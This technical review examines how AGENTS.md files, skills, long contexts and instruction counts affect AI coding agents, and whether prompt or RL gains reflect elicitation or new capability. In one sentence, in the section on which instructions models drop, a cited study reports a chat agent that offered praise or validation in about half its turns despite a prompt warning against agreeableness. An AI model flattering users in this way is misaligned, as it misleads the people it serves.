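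Evidence from other languages is scarce, but *ORACLE-SWE* (2026) includes tasks in Go. In this experiment, a strong model extracted one kind of information about a task, and a weaker model then attempted the task with that information. The table shows how much more often the weaker model succeeded with the information than without it, on Go and Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro.

| Information supplied | Go | Python |
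|---|---|---|
| A test that reproduces the problem | +19% | +28% |
| Which programming interfaces to use | +12% | +11% |
| Details of how the program runs | +10% | +9% |
| Where to edit the code | +6% | +6% |
| Existing tests that must still pass | +2% | +2% |

All the gains except those from existing tests are well above the 2.4 points that developers' AGENTS.md files added in Gloaguen and colleagues' study. The gain from the reproducing test differs between the two languages, while the other gains are similar in both. Text can clearly raise success when it contains something specific to the task. A developer usually writes an AGENTS.md file before knowing what the next task will be, so the file can rarely contain a test for the next bug. It can name the interfaces to use if many tasks involve the same ones.

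An instruction file matters most when the agent has no other information. Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026), in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, had GPT-5.4 and the open model Gemma 4 study five small Python libraries and write AGENTS.md files about them. The same model then had to rebuild each library in a folder that contained only the file. About 13% of GPT-5.4's versions passed all the original tests, and none of Gemma 4's did. GPT-5.4 was most likely to pass every test when its file included steps for rebuilding the library, while Gemma 4 was most likely to pass at least some tests when its file described the functions. Files with more kinds of information did not reliably produce better code.

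Newer models have since surpassed all the models used in these experiments. They may need an instruction file less for facts they can find in the repository, but they would still need it for policies that appear nowhere else.

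## Whether written procedures, called skills, supply what a model lacks

An AGENTS.md file applies to every task in one project, while a skill covers one kind of task in any project. In *SkillsBench*, skills raised success rates much more than AGENTS.md files did in the tests above. Some of that gain may come from knowledge that the model's weights lack. But a skill can also remind a model which method to use, or include a script that does the work.

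### A skill for estimating flood risk

In one SkillsBench task, the agent gets river-flow measurements from the US Geological Survey and must identify which measuring stations face a flood risk. This requires estimating how often a flow of a given size occurs.

The SKILL.md file for this task names the statistical method the agency uses, the Log-Pearson Type III distribution. It also lists which functions to call in a Python library and explains how to interpret their parameters.

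The task's instructions never mention the skill, so the agent has to pick it out by its short description. Agents opened a task's skills in 46% to 99% of runs, depending on the model and harness.

Without the skill, agents improvised, for example by applying a simple threshold or fitting the wrong distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. With the skill, they passed 68.5%. The method is standard in hydrology, so it was probably in the models' training data, but the agents did not choose it without the skill. A skill can therefore supply decisive information even when that information is already in the weights.

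### Gains across 87 tasks

Li and colleagues published SkillsBench in February 2026 and later revised it. The current version has 87 tasks selected from 400 submissions. They ran each of 18 combinations of model and harness on every task three times without skills and three times with skills written by people. Test scripts scored the results.

The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them. All 18 combinations improved, and the gains ranged from 4.1 points (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) to 25.7 points (GLM 5.1). A weaker model with skills could match a stronger one without them. MiniMax M2.7 scored 34.9% with skills, while GLM 5.1 scored 32.7% without.

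| Field | Tasks | Gain in points | No skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% |
| Media production | 5 | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Industrial systems | 14 | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% |
| Office work | 14 | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% |
| Software engineering | 16 | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% |
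| Mathematics | 8 | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% |

Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most in fields whose procedures are rare in training data. The ten tasks with the largest gains account for 7.7 points of the 16.6-point average gain. They improved by 67 points on average, while the other 77 improved by an average of about 10.

The same model could gain different amounts from skills in different harnesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 24.8 points in Google's Gemini CLI, where it opened the skills in 90% of runs, and 19.0 points in OpenHands, where it opened them in 54%. But Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands, although it opened the skills slightly less often in Claude Code. The harness must therefore also affect how a model uses a skill after opening it.

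Tasks with fewer skills or shorter instructions gained more. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, compared with 10.1 for tasks with four or more. The half of the tasks with the shortest instructions gained about 20 points, while the five tasks with the longest gained 0.7. These comparisons are between different tasks, so they do not prove that cutting a long skill would improve it. Some tasks may need long instructions because they are hard.

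On 13 tasks, agents did worse with skills. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four runs out of 54, so some of these losses may be due to chance. In the cases Li and colleagues examined, the skill often prescribed an elaborate procedure where a simpler one would have worked.

### Skills that models write for themselves

If agents benefit simply from having written steps to follow, a model could write those steps itself. Li and colleagues tested this with three combinations of model and harness. An agent first studied the task and wrote skills for it, but was told not to solve it. A fresh agent then attempted the task in a separate session with only those skills.

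| Model and harness | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

A self-written skill can contain only what the model works out from its weights and the task files, so the second agent could have worked out everything in it too. Human-written skills helped a great deal, which suggests that they contain something the model did not supply on its own.

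That does not explain why agents with self-written skills scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than agents with no skills. Li and colleagues examined a few runs with extreme results. In ten of the twelve that used Codex or Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the self-written skills. An unopened skill cannot mislead an agent, and missing runs could account for at most three points of the drop. Much of the drop in these two harnesses therefore remains unexplained.

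In Claude Code, the harm was easier to trace. On one task, writing the skill used up the run before the agent produced its answer. On another, the self-written skill wrongly insisted that a 3D scan was in millimetres, and the agent's result was off by a factor of 1,000. The human-written skill warned against exactly that assumption. (The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre answer as well.)

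In other experiments, the effect of self-written skills was closer to zero. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) tested nine models on investment tasks. Agents opened their own skills in nearly 98% of runs. The average score, excluding one model that failed every task, was 0.366 without skills, 0.371 with self-written skills and 0.528 with human-written ones. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), however, model-written skills often did better than handcrafted ones in a simpler test with a single call to the model and no tools.

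### Missing facts and reliable steps

*SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a skill can supply missing knowledge. Each of its 260 small tasks depended on an arbitrary rule, such as an invented checksum, that appeared only in the matching skill. Without the skill, or with irrelevant text of the same length, four models solved none of the tasks they attempted. With the right skill, they solved between 72% and 100%. The researchers also asked models for specific values, such as the dose of a reagent, from 18 real skills based on research papers. Success rose from 0% without the skill to 69% with it.

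The models already solved ordinary programming and data tasks 87% to 96% of the time. Adding skills found by keyword search did not improve their results and worked no better than adding irrelevant text. For Claude Haiku 4.5, both the skills and the irrelevant text lowered the pass rate by three or four percentage points.

In these tests, skills that supplied a missing fact raised the system limit. But because Sha and colleagues designed the tasks so that nothing else could help, the results do not show how often real skills work this way. The models also answered in a single response, without the tools an agent would have.

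Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They had a language model compare runs with and without skills and label what each skill had contributed. In 65.7% of cases, the skill provided a "procedural anchor", meaning a dependable order of steps, commands or checks. It supplied knowledge that the agent lacked in only 4.5% of cases.

But these skills came from the agents' own earlier attempts at the same tasks, so they could hardly contain much outside knowledge, though they could record what had worked. On a set of Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 59.4% of runs without a skill, 75.5% with skills based on five successful attempts, and 51.6% with skills based on five failures.

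The skill's writer also had to know which attempts had succeeded. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the pass rate was 50.0% without a skill. With skills based on three successes and two failures, it was 74.6% when the attempts were labeled as successes or failures and 40.0% when they were not. The test results were therefore useful, even though they included no new facts about the subject. Where a skill came from successful attempts, the agent could already do the task some of the time, so the skill elicited an existing ability by making success more frequent.

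### How selection and code affect the average

The 16.6-point gain in SkillsBench probably overstates how much a typical skill helps. Li and colleagues ran each candidate task with and without its skills and rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference. This is reasonable for a benchmark meant to compare how well agents use skills, but the average therefore covers only tasks on which skills made a difference. This selection also favours human-written skills over self-written ones, because only the human-written skills had to make a difference for a task to be included.

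The skills were also unusually good, scoring 10.1 out of 12 on the researchers' quality scale, while public skills averaged 6.2. The benchmark also lacks a control with irrelevant text of the same length, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

Public skills have done less well in real software projects. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), which started from 98 of them, found that only a few raised success, by up to 17.7 points. These supplied steps the agent would otherwise have left out. Others lowered success by up to 17.0 points because the agent followed the skill's template instead of the task's explicit instructions.

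*When Skills Don't Help* (2026) reports that skills produced a gain of at most 8.9 points for an agent that solves hacking exercises, and suggests that detailed feedback from the agent's tools already provided much of the information a skill would. However, the 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from −6.8 to 24.6 points, so the experiment cannot rule out a gain as large as the SkillsBench average.

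Some of the gain also comes from code. The largest improvement in SkillsBench, from 1.9% to 94.4% on a task about replaying a language model's cache, involved a skill with a ready-made script and suitable default settings. About 60% of public skills contain only a SKILL.md file, with no separate scripts.

In FinSkillBench, skills raised scores by 0.278 in portfolio construction, where they include tested scripts for finding the best portfolio, but by only 0.054 in the analysis of company accounts. One portfolio calculation uses a table of 900 numbers. When a model copies the table into a tool request, it changes some final digits, which changes the best portfolio. The skill's script receives the exact numbers directly, which written advice could not make happen.

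The agents without skills in FinSkillBench also had no access to the financial tools, so the experiment cannot separate text from code. Let $s_{00}$ be the score with neither, $s_{10}$ with text only, $s_{01}$ with tools only and $s_{11}$ with both. The total gain is then

$$s_{11}-s_{00} = (s_{10}-s_{00}) + (s_{01}-s_{00}) + (s_{11}-s_{10}-s_{01}+s_{00})$$

The last term is the extra benefit of having both, for instance because the text explains how to use the tools. Bek and colleagues measured only the left-hand side, and they say that separating the terms properly requires all four conditions. The code may matter a lot. In a second test, the Hermes harness offered the scripts as ready-made functions, and the gain was twice as large (from 0.354 to 0.679), although the set of models was slightly different.

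### Skills refined through trial

A model can write much better skills if it can test them. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, published in October, start with a skill that identifies the task but gives only generic advice. An optimising agent then improves it as follows:

1. It runs the skill on training tasks and reads the logs to see what went wrong.
2. It writes one or two revised versions and tests them.
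3. A separate session of the model reviews each version and rejects any that make no real change or that agents never open.
4. The optimising agent chooses a version to build on, or stops. It can write at most four versions in total.

The optimising agent's own instructions are also a skill, which it had earlier improved by the same procedure. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, GPT-6 Luna in Codex achieved these pass rates:

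| Skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Self-written, without testing | 42.9% |
| Human-written | 56.4% |
| Refined, with the original optimising instructions | 55.9% |
| Refined, with the improved optimising instructions | 60.7% |

These figures are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues, because Tao and colleagues counted any score above zero as a pass.

Much of the extra knowledge came from the training tasks. The optimising agent's instructions are to read the tasks' tests and, where useful, their reference solutions, which show one correct way to do each task. The agent used GPT-6 Luna too, so the extra knowledge did not come from a stronger model.

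One task asks for the parts of a 3D scene as separate files. With the starting skill, the agent failed every test run. The optimising agent saw that the individual parts passed but the combined ones failed. It then found in the reference program that each part belongs to the nearest named group above it, and that the program converts all positions to whole-scene coordinates. It added both rules to the skill, with a script that applies them, and the agent passed all five test runs. GPT-6 Luna could write the script once it knew the rules, but people had supplied the rules in the reference program.

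The results by field fit this explanation. Refined skills outperformed human-written ones in mathematics (92.0% against 40.0%) and software engineering (65.7% against 47.1%). Human-written skills did better in natural science (67.1% against 57.1%), cybersecurity (68.6% against 51.4%) and finance (37.8% against 26.7%). In the last two fields, refined skills did no better than using no skills. Specialists in these fields may know things that the training tasks don't reveal, though each field has only 5 to 14 tasks.

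*SKILLAXE* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026) describes a method for refining skills without tests or correct answers. A language model compares the agent's work with and without a skill, judges whether the skill or the agent was at fault, and rewrites the skill once. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 26.7% of 77 SkillsBench tasks without skills, 32.5% with model-written skills, 41.6% with the refined versions and 51.9% with human-written skills.

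Refinement mainly helped the agent finish tasks. The share of tasks with a usable output rose from 49.4% to 72.7%, but the share of those outputs that passed fell from 65.8% to 57.1%. When Gautam and colleagues used average scores with partial credit, refined skills scored 27.3%, unrefined skills 25.8% and human-written skills 46.0%. Practice without correct answers seems to make an agent's work more dependable but to add little of what human authors know. The comparison with Skill∞ is loose because that experiment used a different model and allowed more rounds of revision.

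### Why skills helped more than repository files

The developer-written AGENTS.md files that Gloaguen and colleagues tested did not measurably raise success, probably because they mostly repeated what an agent could find in the project. A good skill, by contrast, contains conventions from a field that are not in the task's files.

Skills also match the task better. Every SkillsBench task comes with skills for that kind of problem, while an AGENTS.md file has to cover whatever task the agent is given. A skill can also include a working script. In addition, SkillsBench kept only tasks on which skills made a difference, while Gloaguen and colleagues did not select their tasks that way.

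In software engineering, the effects of skills and AGENTS.md files differ less than the overall averages suggest. The cache task alone accounts for half of the 11.6-point gain from skills. The other fifteen tasks gained about 6 points on average, which is near the top of the range consistent with the AGENTS.md results.

The content and its fit to the task therefore seem to matter more than whether the text is in a skill or a configuration file. The flood-risk instructions would probably help just as much in AGENTS.md, but the agent would also load them for every other task in the project.

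## How much instruction and text a model can use at once

Instructions loaded for every task rarely take up too much space, because a current context window can hold several books. But models use some parts of a long input better than others, and the more rules a prompt contains, the less likely a model is to follow them all.

### Why models use long inputs unevenly

One cause is the softmax step in attention, which divides a total of 1 among all the tokens. Suppose one relevant token scores $s$ points higher than each of $n-1$ irrelevant ones. Its share of the attention is then

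$$a = \frac{e^s}{e^s + n - 1}$$

With $s = 10$, the relevant token gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 tokens, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind cited this division of attention as a reason to cut irrelevant text, according to The Decoder. Yu and colleagues' theorem describes an extreme form of the problem, in which a long enough prompt leads to the same answer for different questions. But the loss isn't inevitable, because training can teach a network to make larger distinctions. To keep half the attention on the relevant token, $s$ only has to rise from 6.9 for 1,000 tokens to 13.8 for a million.

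Training is the second cause. Anthropic points out that short texts are more common than long ones in training data, so models are trained less on connecting distant tokens. Developers can adapt a model to longer inputs by rescaling how it represents token positions, but the model then tracks token order less precisely.

Some kinds of irrelevant text also interfere more than others. A passage that resembles the one the model needs can attract a lot of attention, and a longer input is more likely to contain such a passage. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) compared four kinds of irrelevant text at similar lengths, including passages about things with nearly the same name as the target. Accuracy tended to be lower when the names overlapped more, with a rank correlation of −0.74 for GPT-4.1 and Gemma and −0.26 for Claude. This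 is weak evidence because each correlation comes from only four averages.

### Tests of long inputs

The best-known early test, *Lost in the Middle* (2023), had models answer questions about several documents and look up values in lists of key-value pairs, according to Greyling's *LLM Context Rot*. Models did best when the relevant information was near the beginning or end of the input, and considerably worse when it was in the middle.

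Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. In most of the experiments, models had to answer a question about a sentence hidden in a long text, with eight text lengths and 11 positions for the sentence. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and faster when the question was less similar in meaning to the hidden sentence. Adding even one similar but wrong sentence also lowered accuracy. The hidden sentence's position made no notable difference. Models did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order, and Chroma could not explain why.

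In another Chroma experiment, closer to ordinary use, models answered 306 questions about past conversations, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did significantly better with the short version. Claude models had the largest gap, mainly because they often declined to answer when given the full history. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it benefits from the conclusion that long inputs work badly, but it published its code.

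Newer models still have these problems. In *General Decision Models* (October 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 were least accurate when the evidence was near the middle of inputs of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. The effect of position therefore seems to depend on the task.

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of up to a million tokens. On average, scores for the whole range were 24.3% lower than scores for lengths up to 128,000 tokens. The drop was 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5% for GLM-4.7 with reasoning off. Part of the drop comes from context window size, because the test software cut out the middle of any input that was too long for a model.

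The drop also varied by task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for finding one of several similar requests in a conversation fell from 85.0 to 49.7, but its score for learning from examples in the prompt was still 98.3 over the full range. Difficulty affects scores as well as length. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), leading models did well on several basic tasks at 128,000 tokens, but their scores fell sharply on harder versions of them.

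In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) measured simple recall with an invented world of 8,780 places, guilds and creatures, so no model could know the answers from training. At lengths up to 64,000 tokens, all five models recalled at least 98% of the facts. The longest setting was nominally 512,000 tokens, about half the million-token windows of Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. At that length, Gemini still recalled 93% to 100%, depending on the format of the text, while Claude recalled 67% to 87%.

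### From ten instructions to thousands

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called IFScale. A model writes a business report that must include between 10 and 500 given words, and each word counts as one instruction. The two best of 20 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, were nearly perfect up to about 150 required words. With 500 required words, the highest score was 68%.

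By May 2026, this test had become too easy. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, reports in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* (2026) that current models included all 500 words, so the company extended the list. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words at most list lengths up to 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro started to leave words out at around 750 and missed nearly half the words in a list of 2,000.

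Arize concludes that developers can now write much longer skills and prompts, but acknowledges that including words is only a stand-in for following instructions in general. Eliav's results suggest that it is a poor stand-in. Each of his prompts asked for a short essay and had five fixed rules, such as a word-count range and an exact closing sentence. The other rules required or prohibited particular words. The table shows how often each model followed all the rules.

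| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

The two tests differ partly in how they count success. Small chances of failure add up over many rules, as they do over the steps of a long task. A model that follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, follows all of them less than 2% of the time, so it could score 95% by Arize's measure and almost always fail by Eliav's. Eliav's essays also had to stay within a word limit, which is harder when they must include dozens of required words. Performance collapsed at 80 rules whether the rules were presented as bullet points, plain text, prose or a table.

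Varied rules cause trouble much sooner. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, combined up to 12 constraints from a set of 36 kinds, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. Across 15 models, the average success rate for a single constraint, when a prompt contained $k$ of them, was close to

$$0.72 \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

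With eight constraints this gives 41%, but models satisfied all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5, the best model, satisfied every constraint less than half the time once there were seven, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer. Many of these constraints are much stranger than anything in a normal AGENTS.md file, so models can probably follow more rules than this in real files.

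### Which instructions models drop

In IFScale, models were more likely to miss words near the end of the list, and this bias was strongest when the list had 150 to 200 words. With much longer lists, they missed words throughout. When they missed a word, they usually left it out entirely instead of using a different form of it.

Performance also depends on the kind of rule. Vasileva found that it declined twice as fast on rules about structure, such as the number of sentences, as on rules about vocabulary. A model can satisfy "include this word" at one point in the text, but it has to keep track of a word count until the end.

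In a long conversation, a model can keep following rules that require something while increasingly breaking rules that forbid something. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested eight formatting rules in a simulated debugging session. By turn 13, Mistral Large 3 still included a required incident number in every response but used banned bullet points in 63% of them. Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule, so not every model shows this decline.

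Rules about manner may fail from the start. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined a chat agent used in a randomized trial. The agent used its scripted endings in 98% of sessions and kept 72% of replies within a two-sentence limit. Its prompt also included a warning against being too agreeable, but the agent offered praise or validation in about half its turns.

### Instructions that conflict

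Vasileva also wrote 444 prompts that no answer could satisfy, such as one that banned the letter "e" but required the word "telephone". In conflicts of this type, the models included the required word 73% of the time and never followed the ban. When a ban on digits conflicted with a requirement for numbers that add up to a given total, the models followed the ban 91% of the time. All 15 models had the same priorities even though the prompts gave neither rule priority, which suggests that the priorities came from training.

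When a harness joins several instruction files, developers can create such conflicts without noticing. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* tested whether a model follows a rule in CLAUDE.md less often when AGENTS.md contradicts it. Any effect was probably small, because adherence changed little overall. The paper also cites earlier work in which models responded more to signs of authority or expertise than to formal priority markers, so role labels on messages may not reliably determine which instruction a model follows.

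Wrong information can do more damage than a contradictory rule. *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) retells a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing an old Pokémon game, spent many hours looking for tea to give a guard. The guard wants a drink, but it only has to be tea in a later remake of the game.

### A budget for one configuration file

An AGENTS.md file of 641 words is somewhat shorter than the median set of instructions in Zarzycki's census. Breunig cites Google's figure of about 700,000 words per million tokens, which makes the file about 920 tokens long. Commands and file paths use more tokens per word, so 1,200 is a cautious estimate. Claude Fable 5.2 has a context window of a million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and a 1,200-token file takes up 0.12% of it.

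Models start breaking rules long before the context window is full. If each statement has about 15 words and half the statements are rules, as in Zarzycki's census, the file contains about 21 rules. In Eliav's test, Claude Sonnet 5 followed all the rules in 75% of essays when given 20 rules. Four such files would fill less than 0.5% of the window but contain more than 80 rules, and with 80 rules no model in that test followed all of them more than 2% of the time.

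A model's recall can also worsen before its context window is full. Sonnet 5's recall had started to decline at the nominal 256,000-token setting, about a quarter of its window. Once an agent has read that much code and output, the configuration file makes up less than 0.5% of the text in its context.

This estimate is rough because many rules in an AGENTS.md file don't apply to a given task, and an agent can check and correct its work. How well an agent follows the file depends on how many rules apply at once and how hard they are to satisfy.

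### What the remedies achieve

The simplest remedy is to put less text in the context. Anthropic recommends using the smallest set of useful tokens, and Chroma's comparison of 300-token and 113,000-token prompts shows how much this can help. But Chroma's short prompts contained exactly the relevant parts, and a developer writing an AGENTS.md file cannot know which instructions will be relevant to the next task.

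When text is loaded on demand, the agent chooses what to read. Claude Code, for example, searches for most project files only as it needs them. Anthropic gives no measurements of the benefit. In Khatri's small experiment, wiki pages that agents could open as needed did not improve on a complete AGENTS.md file.

For long sessions, a harness can summarise the history. Claude Code's summaries keep design decisions and unresolved bugs. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that a summary can lose details that only later turn out to matter.

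*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that limiting the context can backfire. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36% with the full history and by 50% with a compressed history. Adding irrelevant text also lowered success, but did not significantly change how fast success declined with more steps. The paper therefore attributes the decline to the number of dependent steps rather than the length of the context. It warns against crude truncation, but a careful summary might do better.

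A harness can also repeat a rule when it becomes relevant. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes agents that stop running tests after each edit as a session grows, although the instruction is still in the system prompt. Its harness adds short reminders as user messages when the rule applies. The reminders plausibly help, but the paper's evidence is practical experience, not a controlled comparison.

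Each agent starts with an empty context. Anthropic describes subagents that read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) trained a model to divide long documents among agents in this way. On a task of finding the most common words, the model used a method that discards information, and its results got worse as the documents got longer. Summaries work poorly when the answer depends on small details from every part of the text.

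Vasileva tested three ways to help models follow more constraints at once. Asking models to plan first did not help. Having them correct their answer in a second pass, or counting the best of five attempts, let them handle one or two more constraints. Allowing more output also helped DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose complete success rate then fell below 50% at five constraints instead of three.

Most of these remedies avoid the limit by giving the model less to handle at once. Correction passes and longer outputs extend the chain-of-thought limit a little, because the model can reread and revise its own text. Separate agents can raise the system limit, because together they can process more text than one window holds. None of these remedies changes how much a fixed model can use in a single pass. The large improvement on IFScale between 2025 and 2026 came from new models with different weights.

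## How to tell elicitation from a capability gain

When a newer model follows more instructions than an older one, the difference comes from the weights. A higher score from a fixed model with a new prompt, skill or harness is harder to interpret. Researchers can look for signs of elicitation or a capability gain by sampling the model many times, fine-tuning it lightly, removing the information the new setup adds to the prompt, or giving the old and new setups the same budget.

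### Repeated sampling

The most common test is to run the old prompt many more times. If it succeeds 2% of the time, for example, 100 attempts will usually include a success, so a new prompt that raises the rate may only help the model produce more often a solution it could already find. If all 100 attempts fail, a much higher success rate with the new prompt is better evidence of a capability gain.

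The number of failures limits how high the old success rate could be. After $n$ failures in a row, the highest rate still compatible with the data at 95% confidence is the $p$ that satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{or roughly} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is 3% after 100 failures and 0.3% after 1,000.

To estimate pass@k, researchers usually make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ successes, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ attempts contains at least one of them:

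$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With two successes in 200 attempts, the estimate of pass@100 is 75%.

With a large $k$, a model can also succeed by luck. Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Programming tasks with thorough tests are less prone to this problem, because a guess almost never passes every test.

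Since the success rate also depends on the prompt, spreading the attempts over several wordings makes the test stricter.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Researchers have used repeated sampling most heavily in a dispute over whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives models new abilities. RLVR has a model attempt problems with checkable answers, then changes the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. Developers use it to train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

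Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning mostly does not give models new reasoning capacity. They compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

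For example, suppose the base model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%, while the trained model solves A in 90% and never solves B.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass@1 | 3.5% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Training has made the model far more useful for anyone who asks once, but it has also removed a rare solution.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models had reached right answers by luck. They read every chain of thought that led to a right answer on the hardest GSM8K problems. Of the 25 problems the base model had solved, 24 had at least one valid chain of thought. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they measured this on only two problems. Distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did raise the score at every $k$.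 *The Invisible Leash* (2025) supports their main result, reporting that models trained with RLVR lose more solvable questions than they gain.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k counts right answers reached through bad reasoning. They counted an attempt as a success only if its answer was right and a language model judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, an RLVR-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B beat its base model at every $k$ up to 1,024.

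They also proved why a reward for the final answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, $\beta$ the smaller chance for faulty reasoning, and $p_c$ the share of attempts with correct reasoning. In GRPO, the training method described earlier, each attempt has an "advantage" that determines how much training strengthens or weakens it. With large groups of attempts, the average advantages are

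$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for correct reasoning}, \qquad \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for faulty reasoning}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The first is positive and the second negative, so correct reasoning becomes more common.

This theorem does not refute Yue and colleagues, because it describes a shift from faulty reasoning to correct reasoning that the model could already produce, which many people would call elicitation. The measurements are better evidence against Yue and colleagues, but they depend on a judge model with only eight billion parameters, and the problems Yue and colleagues checked by hand suggest that lucky guesses were uncommon there.

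The strongest counterexamples come from tasks on which the base model never succeeds. Ordinary RLVR cannot learn from these, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. GRPO calculates the advantage of attempt $i$ from its reward $r_i$ and the average reward $\bar r$ of its group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

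where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are zero, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the training.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, got around this by giving partial credit. They took puzzles in the style of Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots, and rewrote them in a programming language of their own, so the model could not have seen it in pretraining. Qwen3-4B failed all 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each. Training it with a reward only for complete solutions produced no improvement. They then rewarded the model for each test case its program passed, and after about 100 steps switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for roughly another 450 steps, then climbed to nearly 100%.

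If the puzzles were equally hard, 12,800 failures would mean the original success rate was below about 0.02%, so "sharpening" doesn't describe this result well. However, the partial rewards could only work because the model already passed some test cases, so it had parts of the ability and training combined them.

*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a smaller gain of the same kind. A model that reads images solved no mazes with at least five steps and two turns, even with up to 512 attempts. After RLVR, it solved about 10% of mazes with two turns.

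*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. The researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. Within that range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. When they applied reinforcement learning to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could only occasionally solve, pass@128 rose for those problems and for longer ones.

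They also tested the same arithmetic in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to the new setting if at least 1% of the pretraining data came from that setting, but not if the share was 0.1% or less. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes the similar view that the result depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task.

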